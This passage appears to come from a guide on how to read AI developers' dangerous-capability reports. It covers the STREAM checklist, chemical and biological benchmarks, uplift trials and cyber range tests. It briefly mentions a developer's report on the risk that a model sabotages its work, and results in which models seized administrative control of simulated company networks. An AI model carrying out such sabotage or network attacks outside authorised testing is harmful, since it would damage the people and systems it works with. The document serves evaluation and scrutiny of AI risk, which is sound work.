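To its credit, Anthropic did not rely on the survey alone. It called its position a gray zone and prepared a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, following the standard its policy sets for models above the threshold. The model already had the security required at that level. A mistake in the classification would therefore have changed less in practice than the wording suggests, and the sabotage report deserved more of a reader's attention than the sixteen survey answers.

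By May 2026 Anthropic was leading with a different kind of claim, a comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. That can be true without showing how dangerous either model is. To find that out, a reader has to open the report on the stronger model and start again with the claim made there.

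## Check what information the report gives

After identifying the company's claim and the tests that support it, the next step is to check whether the report describes those tests well enough for anyone to judge them. The most practical checklist is STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. It grew out of a checklist by Luca Righetti, who criticized OpenAI's o1-preview report. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on STREAM.

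STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) in chemistry and biology, though most of its criteria also make sense for tests of cyber or AI research skills. It has 28 criteria in six groups. At most 23 normally apply to any one test, because some depend on whether grading is human or automated and others on whether there is a human baseline.

### What to look for

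The criteria on threat relevance cover how a test relates to a danger. The report should state who the attacker is, what kind of weapon they would pursue, which of the model's abilities would help them, and whether any score would rule the danger in or out. It should also give a sample question with an answer and say how typical the question is. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a score of 71% on a troubleshooting test is meant to reflect a beginner's abilities or an expert's. These details matter more now than in 2025. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, reports that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore focused on whether the model could replace or accelerate expert researchers,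 and a test of beginners' laboratory problems has little bearing on that.

Nine criteria concern how the developer built and graded the test. Readers need the number of questions, the answer format, and the names or qualifications of whoever wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded the answers, the report should describe their expertise, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If another model did the grading, readers need its name, its instructions and any comparison with expert graders. Without these details, outsiders can't distinguish the model's mistakes from the grader's. A rigid answer key can reject a correct answer given in different units, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders favored models from their own family. If the developer ran only 50 questions from a 300-question test, the score also depends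 on which questions it chose.

To show how the testers elicited the model's abilities, the report should identify the version of the model they used, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability, that it refused to answer, or that the testers gave it a poor setup. A model can score lower without its safeguards, as OpenAI's o1 did on two chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the extra training that stops a model from refusing can also make it less able. They want developers to test both versions and to be specific about methods. For example, "custom fine-tuning" means little unless the report describes the data and the technique.

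STREAM asks for an average or another suitable statistic, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. On open-ended tasks, the best score can matter as much as the average, since one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. Uncertainty can change the conclusion. Suppose the 71% on the troubleshooting test represents 22 correct answers out of 31. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 53% to 84%, so if experts average 60%, we can't tell whether the model is better. With 220 correct answers out of 310, the interval narrows to about 66–76%, and the model is probably ahead. Under the detailed rubric, the report should also confirm whether it gives the highest score that the testers obtained under any conditions. Otherwise, a company could publish 71% from its standard setup and leave out the 85% that it got with better tools.

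A human baseline needs nearly as much description as the model's score. The developer should report how many people took the test, what they knew, how they were recruited, how long they had, which tools they could use and what they stood to gain by doing well. Experts who rush through the questions without internet access score lower than they otherwise would, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of specialists. Comparisons with older models can also mislead, because each new model can look only slightly better than the last even as the series comes to far outperform the experts.

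The final group, on interpretation, applies once to the whole set of chemical and biological tests. The developer should state its conclusion, explain which evidence counted most, and describe the results that would have led to a higher risk rating. It should also predict how performance might improve over the next three to six months, state how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and report any serious disagreement. Without any of this, a reader may understand every test but not how the company reached its decision. Disagreement is easily lost in a summary, as it was in Anthropic's summary of its staff survey on Opus 4.6.

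### Grading a report

For each criterion, STREAM lists minimum details and further details for full credit. A report gets half a point if it gives all the minimum details, and a full point if it also gives all or most of the further ones. Further details normally can't make up for a missing minimum detail.

Take the criterion about what a score can show. To meet the minimum, the report has to indicate whether the test could provide compelling evidence that a model has or lacks the ability. For full credit, it must also give the scores that would count as such evidence, justify them and state when the company chose them. If outsiders designed the test and interpret its scores differently, the report should mention that too. Here is how the criterion applies to three versions of the invented troubleshooting result:

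| Text in the report | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 71%, below our level of concern." | 0 | It is unclear how much the test could prove. |
| The same, plus "We use this test to rule out expert-level troubleshooting." | 0.5 | The purpose is clear, but there is no threshold. |
| The same, plus "A score below 75%, the average of 12 virologists, rules it out. We set this threshold before testing the model." | 1 | The threshold, the reason and the timing are all there. |

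A generous grader might give the first version half a point, because "below our level of concern" implies that low scores are reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues tried to reduce differences between graders by having five people grade two real reports with a late draft of the criteria and then clarifying the wording, but some judgment remains. They also give full credit on this criterion to a company that gives no threshold but states that the test plays no significant part in its safety assessment, because readers then know they can ignore the score.

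Under the standard, a report is sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every applicable criterion. A reader will usually learn more from the list of gaps than from the total, because the total weights all criteria equally even though some gaps matter more than others. For example, a missing human baseline can make an evaluation score meaningless, while a missing forecast doesn't affect what the score means.

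STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one place. If a benchmark's designers published expert scores and the developer left them out, the developer gets no credit for them. But readers forming their own view of the model should still look those scores up, as Righetti did for ProtocolQA. Where a company issues both a short card and a long safety report, as Google did for Argon, it makes sense to grade the long one.

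### What three detailed reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies published far less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table comparing developers' tests, lists minimal details and no quantitative results for Meta's work on chemical, biological and related threats.

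For most tests, two analysts graded independently and recorded the passages that supported each judgment. All three authors then met to resolve disagreements, using a majority vote in a few cases. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. Because time was short, only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, though all three authors discussed it afterwards.

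Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria, presumably because they treated the alternatives as one. For 16 of them, at least one report met the minimum on at least one test, and for eight of those 16 a report earned full credit. No report met the minimum for the other seven. These totals describe an imaginary report that combines the best parts of all three. The real ones did much worse on any given test:

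| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Much of the missing information would have been easy to add. For example, the developers left out question counts and expert scores that they could have copied from a benchmark's original paper. They also omitted different things, so each could have improved by including what the others reported.

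The seven criteria that nobody met included three of the most important: example questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion. Anthropic's report on Claude 4, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway" but gave no example question. From that description, a reader can't tell whether the questions require a model to recall isolated facts or to plan a project, and a high score would mean something quite different in each case.

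Anthropic came closest to saying which results would have changed its overall conclusion, since it published thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how the results would have had to combine. OpenAI could have published the "indicative thresholds" that, according to its policy, its staff set beforehand. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk, which a company could later depart from if it learned something new.

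The comparison has limits. All three authors had helped write STREAM, so they were grading the companies against their own idea of good reporting. The companies had published their reports before the standard existed, so they could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that other people might grade some items differently, and that three reports from one spring may not represent the industry. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Anthropic later gave some support to this impression when it registered in advance what result would worry it in one trial of Opus 4.6. This is close to what STREAM recommends, but it did not cover the company's whole conclusion.

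### Larger samples

Two studies from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning suggest that weakly supported claims are common well beyond biology. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. On a three-point scale aligned with the OECD's work on AI policy, 38.1% of the claims were well supported (interval 33.5–42.8%) and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Support was weakest for safety claims, of which 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated.

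A reader shouldn't apply these percentages to a 200-page system card from a leading company, because Hugging Face cards are usually much shorter and many describe models that nobody expects to be dangerous. The useful finding is that, within the sample, the claims that matter most for safety had the weakest support.

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, a smaller sample but one closer to the documents discussed here. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, could be directly verified from the information released with them. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the procedure and lack of access to the materials. A reader can partly overcome ambiguous wording by restating the claim, but can't reconstruct a procedure the company never described.

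A company can also disclose how it ran a test without giving outsiders enough to verify the results. The Norwegian research laboratory Simula found that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in a 2026 Anthropic report. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that some of the headline results depend on internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. A company might meet every STREAM criterion and still leave outsiders in this position, because it could describe a private test fully without releasing the questions. Readers would then have to trust the figures, but they could at least judge whether the figures supported the conclusion.

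### Tests that STREAM does not cover

As of December 2026, there is no obvious sign of a second version of STREAM, an extension to another danger, or formal adoption by a developer. This is a pity, because companies now rely less on the benchmarks it was written for. For example, Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 4.6 relied on trials with human participants and a staff survey.

For uplift studies, STREAM's authors offer only preliminary advice, which they drew from interviews with people who had run such studies. Several of their points translate into questions for a reader:

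- How did the researchers define a "novice", and where did they find the participants? Employees of an AI company may be better with computers than most attackers.
- Did the participants know how to use the model well? People with access to a model often use it less than researchers expect, and some don't realize that they can upload photographs of a failed experiment.
- Were the model's safeguards active?
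- What could the control group use? Search engines now include AI answers, and participants can open a chatbot at home.
- How large an effect could the study have detected? A small trial that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one.

Most of these problems make a model look less helpful than it is, so a report that doesn't discuss them shouldn't be very reassuring. The main exception is training given only to the group with the model, which may also teach some biology and so exaggerate the model's contribution.

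For other kinds of test, a reader can use more general advice. ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by an international network of government AI institutes. ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainties and any conflicts of interest. The first four overlap with STREAM, but are much less specific and have no grading scale. The last is a useful addition because readers may not know whether the consultancy that wrote a test, or the experts who graded it, also work for the developer. ISED also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, since scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may not reflect any real difference between two models.

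For a single report on biological risk, STREAM remains a better choice than the other formats researchers have proposed, because its questions are so concrete. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on the subject and presents a short summary format that includes instructions for challenging a result. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a working tool that tracks gaps in the reporting of more than 100,000 results on 635 benchmarks. *Audit Cards* (Staufer and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on who carried out an evaluation and under what conditions.

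### Which gaps have an excuse

Some omissions are responsible, and *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* can help a reader tell which. This March 2025 issue brief comes from the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It reflects preliminary thinking across the Forum's member companies and divides information about biological tests into three tiers. The first is for the public and includes the research question, general method, participants' expertise, main findings, limitations and, for a benchmark, one example question with any hazardous parts removed. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, and includes complete threat models and detailed methods. Information in the third, such as private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model, should go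 only to those who need it to protect the public or make a decision.

The public tier is useful because it comes from the developers' own industry body, so they can hardly call it naive about security. In March 2025 the brief recommended publishing an example question, yet Reed and colleagues found none in the three reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between April and June. The brief also recommended that studies with human participants include the human scores, on the grounds that this was unlikely to add to the risk. When a company omits something its own industry body considers safe to publish, a reader can reasonably ask for a better explanation than security.

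| Detail | Reason to withhold it | What to expect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions and runs, grading method, human scores | Hardly ever a good one | The details themselves |
| Example question | It may name a pathogen or a sensitive technique | A redacted question that still shows the difficulty |
| Elicitation methods | Attackers or competitors could copy them | Tools, budget and hours of work, plus an attestation |
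| Full set of questions | It may be hazardous, and later models could train on it | An account of how experts wrote and checked it |
| A working way around the safeguards | Attackers could use it at once | Possibly an account once the developer has fixed the problem |

Experts disagree about how much developers should publish about their elicitation methods. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted these methods published, but there was no consensus, so the brief places the details in the second tier. It suggests that companies could still publish general information, such as the number of hours they spent. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish far more. Both positions are defensible for a clever technique that makes a model better at dangerous work, but neither gives a company a reason to hide whether the model had web search.

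How much a company should disclose also depends on what it claims. Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability, because tests the model failed are less useful to an attacker and outsiders need the details to check the claim. But if a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts in its brief that the company may keep most of the hazardous material private. In biology, most leading companies now make claims about their safeguards instead of claiming that their models lack dangerous abilities, so they have a stronger case for secrecy than they did in 2024. Readers will often have to rely on someone who has seen the missing details.

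Under STREAM's attestation rule, a developer loses no credit for leaving out sensitive information if its report includes an independent party's attestation that covers those specific details. "We consulted external experts throughout" is not enough, because readers can't tell from it what the experts saw or whether they were satisfied. A useful attestation might read, "We reviewed all the prompts and tools used in this test and found that they followed current best practice."

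A reader should also check who controlled the redactions. SecureBio, which follows the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluators, lets developers point out confidential business information in its reports before publication, but doesn't let them remove results for being unfavorable. It also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions, which is especially helpful because readers have no other way to tell how much the missing text matters.

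A detail may be missing for an innocent reason even when there is no security excuse and no attestation. Safety teams write these reports under pressure, and someone may have forgotten to include the number of runs. Reed and colleagues also suggest that the developers may not have thought of some items. Whatever the cause, the claim has less support than it would have had with the detail, and a company that meant to include it can publish a correction.

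### Good reporting and good testing

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report can earn full marks for a deeply flawed test if it gives readers the information they need to notice the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

The third version of the troubleshooting result, which earned a full point above, is an example. Even if the company also revealed that the test has 31 multiple-choice questions, described the virologists and met every other criterion, the test would still be poor evidence for the company's conclusion. The model scored 71%, below the 75% threshold, but the confidence interval reaches 84%, so the model's true ability could easily be above the threshold. Multiple-choice questions also show little about whether a model can diagnose a problem without a list of possible answers. Full disclosure lets a reader find both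 weaknesses in a few minutes, though it doesn't make the test any better.

Poor reporting can also make a test look less informative than it is. All three reports in the 2025 comparison included a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the experts' scores, which the other two reports included. Its account of the test met at most five of 19 criteria. The fault was in the reporting, since the same test, with small differences in the questions and format, looked considerably more informative in the other companies' reports. A reader could fill part of the gap with the expert scores in SecureBio's own paper, allowing for the harder version the experts took.

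Outsiders can't fill in the missing information about Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons, because they have no paper to consult and no sample question to read. The questions may be excellent, but until Anthropic publishes an example or an independent party describes what the questions require, a reader can't use the score to support a claim that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

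## Judge whether the test measures the danger

A developer can disclose every detail of a test that has little to do with the danger in question. Researchers who design exams and surveys say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers claim it measures. A driving theory exam, for example, is a valid test of knowledge of road rules but not of parking skill.

Validity is especially hard here because developers can't ask volunteers to release a pathogen or black out a city. Nearly every dangerous-capability eval is therefore a proxy, a safe task that stands in for a harmful one. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay from the UK's AI Security Institute, says evaluators need clear evidence that each proxy is appropriate and should work with domain experts to get it. If a report doesn't include such evidence, a reader can still roughly check whether the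 proxy is appropriate.

### From the harm to the test

The check has four steps:

1. Name the harm and the person or group who would cause it.
2. List what they would have to do, from the first search to the finished attack.
3. Find the step at which such people fail today.
4. Ask whether the test samples that step.

Suppose the invented troubleshooting test, on which the model scored 71%, belongs to a threat model about a biology graduate working alone to rebuild a known virus. The graduate needs materials, equipment, a protocol, manual skill and a way to work out why experiments fail. If most such people give up after failed experiments, the test comes close to measuring help with their main obstacle. If most fail because suppliers turn down their orders, even a perfect score would mean little extra danger.

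In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno offers a useful picture of the middle two steps, "ladders and gates". A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard it is for that actor to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is the actor's expertise, money, equipment and contacts. A state weapons program starts with most of its rungs in place and a lone novice with very few, and AI can add some of the missing ones. A model that diagnoses failed experiments might supply the last rung for a graduate who already has a laboratory. It would add little for a state that employs experienced virologists, or for a novice who has no laboratory and therefore no experiments to diagnose.

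CSIS lists six things an evaluation should measure: the harm and its threshold; the actor and what they already have; the bottleneck the model eases; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the obstacles that remain; and whether the same ability also helps defenders. A score on a set of questions covers at most part of the third item, the bottleneck, so the developer has to argue for the rest.

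A low score rules out more when an attacker has no way around the task tested. If an attack requires every step and the attacker can't complete one of them without help, a model that clearly fails at that step doesn't make the attack possible, however good it is at the others. But many attacks can be carried out in several ways, and a model that is useless for one may help with another. AISI found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so it does not treat a low score in one area as evidence about the rest. Results from a single kind of task are therefore weak evidence that a model is incapable in general.

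### What the answer format does to a score

The format of the questions can affect whether a test shows a difference between models. All three of the 2025 reports in the STREAM comparison used some version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI reported that o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, in which they have to find every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues think the easier single-answer format may have hidden a real improvement, although OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

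In the harder format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it judges all of them correctly. A model guessing at random would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question once in 1,024. When it only has to pick one answer, a model can often eliminate the implausible options or recognize a familiar fact without understanding the rest of the problem. Neither format is much like laboratory work, where nobody supplies a list of answers.

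The two scores of 59% may also reflect saturation. A test can stop separating models well below 100%, for instance because some of its questions are broken. A developer that reports "no improvement over our previous model" on a saturated test has shown almost nothing, since the test could not have detected much improvement. When two models of different ages get the same score, a reader should look for results on a harder version of the test before concluding that they are equally capable.

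In a more recent example from cybersecurity, SecurityWeek reports that Astra, an OpenAI model for which the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the original test no longer separated models, OpenAI also used a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score may have been lower partly because Astra's training data included information about the older flaws. Either way, the newer version leaves room for a later model to show improvement, while a reader can learn from the perfect score only that the old test has reached its limit.

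### What a human baseline adds

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether any of the models were good. Reed and colleagues added the expert scores that the tests' creators had published. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

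However, one of the six comparisons was unfair. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer, while Gemini had to choose only one, which made the model look stronger relative to the experts than it was. A fair baseline uses the same questions in the same format. Besides the time, tools and incentives that STREAM covers, AISI considers whether participants are paying attention and whether their expertise fits the threat model.

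An unfair human baseline can make a model look stronger than it is if the experts were rushed, or weaker if they could search the web and the model couldn't. The right baseline depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can't replace expert researchers, the baseline should be good researchers with their usual tools. If the claim is that it can't help novices, the evaluation needs at least two comparisons. Comparing the model with experts tests whether its advice is as good as a mentor's, and comparing it with novices who have only a search engine shows what they can already do.

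Even a fair expert score has to be interpreted carefully. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives an expert average of 21.1% on the virology questions that don't require images. This is a good baseline because the developer tested its model on the same questions in the recommended format, and the report warns that the results don't apply to the full test, which includes 172 questions with images. But the experts lost all credit for a question if they misjudged one statement out of as many as ten, so 21.1% doesn't mean that virologists fail to solve four out of five problems in their laboratories. A model that scores 40% is better than virologists at this kind of exam, but not necessarily twice as good at virology.

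### When similar tests disagree

Two tests can have nearly the same description and still give different pictures of the same models. ProtocolQA, one of the tests OpenAI relied on for o1-preview, and BioLP-bench both test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. The creator of BioLP-bench compared two models from 2024:

| | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original version) | 48% | 7.1% |
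| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% |
| Human experts | about 79% | about 38% |

GPT-4o and Claude score almost the same on ProtocolQA, but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scores more than twice as high. BioLP-bench's creator took this as a sign that the tests may not measure what people think they measure, and said that nobody knew what caused the difference.

Difficulty partly explains the models' lower scores on BioLP-bench, since the experts also scored about half as much on it as on ProtocolQA. But the models also fell further behind the experts. GPT-4o reached about two thirds of the experts' score on ProtocolQA and under half on BioLP-bench, while Claude went from about 60% to less than 20%. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions may have narrowed the gap on ProtocolQA. The two tests also used different experts, with graduate students taking BioLP-bench and PhD-level scientists taking ProtocolQA.

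A company that had run only ProtocolQA would have reported that the models were about equally good at troubleshooting. A reader should trust a conclusion about a general skill more if two tests by different designers support it, and should take a single test's result as showing only how the models did on that test.

### People with a model on a screen

Uplift studies include the person who would use the model, whom question tests leave out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring at least three things: how well people do with ordinary tools, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do with the AI. Without the AI-alone result, it is hard to tell whether participants contributed anything or just copied the model's answers.

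Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio ran a study of this kind with biology problems that people solve on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used only the internet, and others could also use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

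That figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so they rose from 5:95 to about 17:83, nearly a fourfold increase with these rounded numbers. The gap between the two ratios can be much larger when success is common. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. If half of those without AI had succeeded, about 82% of those with it would have, which is well short of double the rate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word specifies neither the study design nor the quantity being estimated. Readers need both underlying success rates to judge the size of an effect.

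On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI. The experts had answered in the same format, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resources except AI or colleagues. Novices with AI also outscored the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. But the models often scored higher on their own. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. The average participant was therefore not using the models to their full ability, and a more skilled user might have done considerably better.

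Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the multiple-choice and written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each. The virology result therefore reflects many answers from only ten people, and it may depend on who they were.

On one long virology task in this study, AI made no significant difference to scores, which were 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. But Zhang and colleagues had given participants the published paper that described the method. They suspect this removed a step where AI might have helped, because participants could read the method instead of searching for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help with such work.

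The study's abstract also states that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. The main text states more precisely that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. Participants who didn't mention difficulty had not necessarily tested the safeguards. And the virology test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so its questions may rarely have triggered refusals. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the safeguards would work against someone who asked for help with a weapon.

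### People with a model in a laboratory

Before 2026, there was very little public evidence from real laboratories. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two such studies from 2025. One had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other had ten participants. The five with AI tended to do better, but the study was too small to confirm a difference.

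Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, then ran a trial much like the one Righetti had proposed in 2024, and he was a senior author of the resulting paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, about four fifths of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they received only safety training. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

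The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers registered in advance that the main outcome would be completion of the middle three. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a rate ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

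AI may still have helped. With only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers designed an analysis pooling all the tasks only after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated from it that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling.

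Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that, instead of reporting "no significant difference", researchers should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter for safety and then test whether the data exclude it. By that standard, this trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices five times as successful, but it can't exclude a doubling.

More than half of the internet group in the trial succeeded at cell culture, contrary to a common belief that it is the bottleneck. The researchers had expected it to be hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. Assembling DNA and producing the virus stopped far more people than they had anticipated. A developer that had relied on expert opinion in the third step of the check might have built its test around cell culture, and so measured a model's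 help with something many novices can do without it.

The models outscored most virologists on questions but helped novices little, probably in part because experts write the questions. Experts include the right details and terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

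### What this means for reports that rely on questions

Few leading models still fail easy question tests in biology, so developers can seldom use these tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The laboratory trial suggests that readers should not assume a model that passes will increase what novices can do in proportion to its score. They should treat a pass as a reason to ask for an uplift study, preferably one that includes physical work if the bottleneck is physical.

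The uplift study needs the same scrutiny. In the Active Site trial, participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But they had only eight weeks and a fixed schedule, and many were new to using AI for this purpose, all limits that a determined attacker could overcome. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), thinks it is still unclear whether trials of this kind overestimate or underestimate real effects. He also stresses that the trial directly addresses only one threat model, a novice doing laboratory work. It provides little evidence on whether a model could help a team of experts design something new.

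Uplift is also hard to translate into risk. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The age of the tested models is a bigger problem. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and by December 2026 the models in it were over a year old. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes from a set of scientific computing tasks that you can infer little about a newer model from an older model's score. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence that a company's 2026 model does not help novices. The models in the trial gave wrong sequences and reagents, and newer models may no longer make such errors.

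Other findings should last longer. The internet group used no AI, so its 6.6% completion rate remains a useful baseline for future trials, at least until search tools or teaching videos change a lot. A new model that answers questions better won't remove the need for manual skill. The trial is therefore more informative in late 2026 about novices and laboratories than about AI.

Companies can't easily run a new trial for every release. This one took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and cost $1.9 million. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check what scores on the quicker question tests mean. Vaccaro and colleagues would use statistical models to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. That would need many more trials than exist, and benchmarks on which the best models don't already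 score near the maximum. For now, a reader should ask which models the participants used and how much better the new model is at the steps where those participants got stuck.

### Puzzles and networks

In cybersecurity, testers can get much closer to the real task, because a simulated company network can run the same software as a real one. The familiar capture-the-flag puzzle isolates one problem and is known to have a solution. An attack on a network requires a long series of decisions, and one dead end can waste hours.

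The two kinds of test gave very different impressions of the same models in spring 2026. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that on the hardest level of AISI's 95 puzzles, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. AISI also tested them on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, according to gentic.news. A reader who saw only the puzzle scores would have overestimated how reliably the models could carry out a whole attack. Still, both models sometimes succeeded, which might have surprised a reader who had dismissed the puzzles as unrealistic.

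Models have improved quickly on network tests since then. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest simulated network. Zero Energy is much better protected than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. The models were told only to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical problem ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168.

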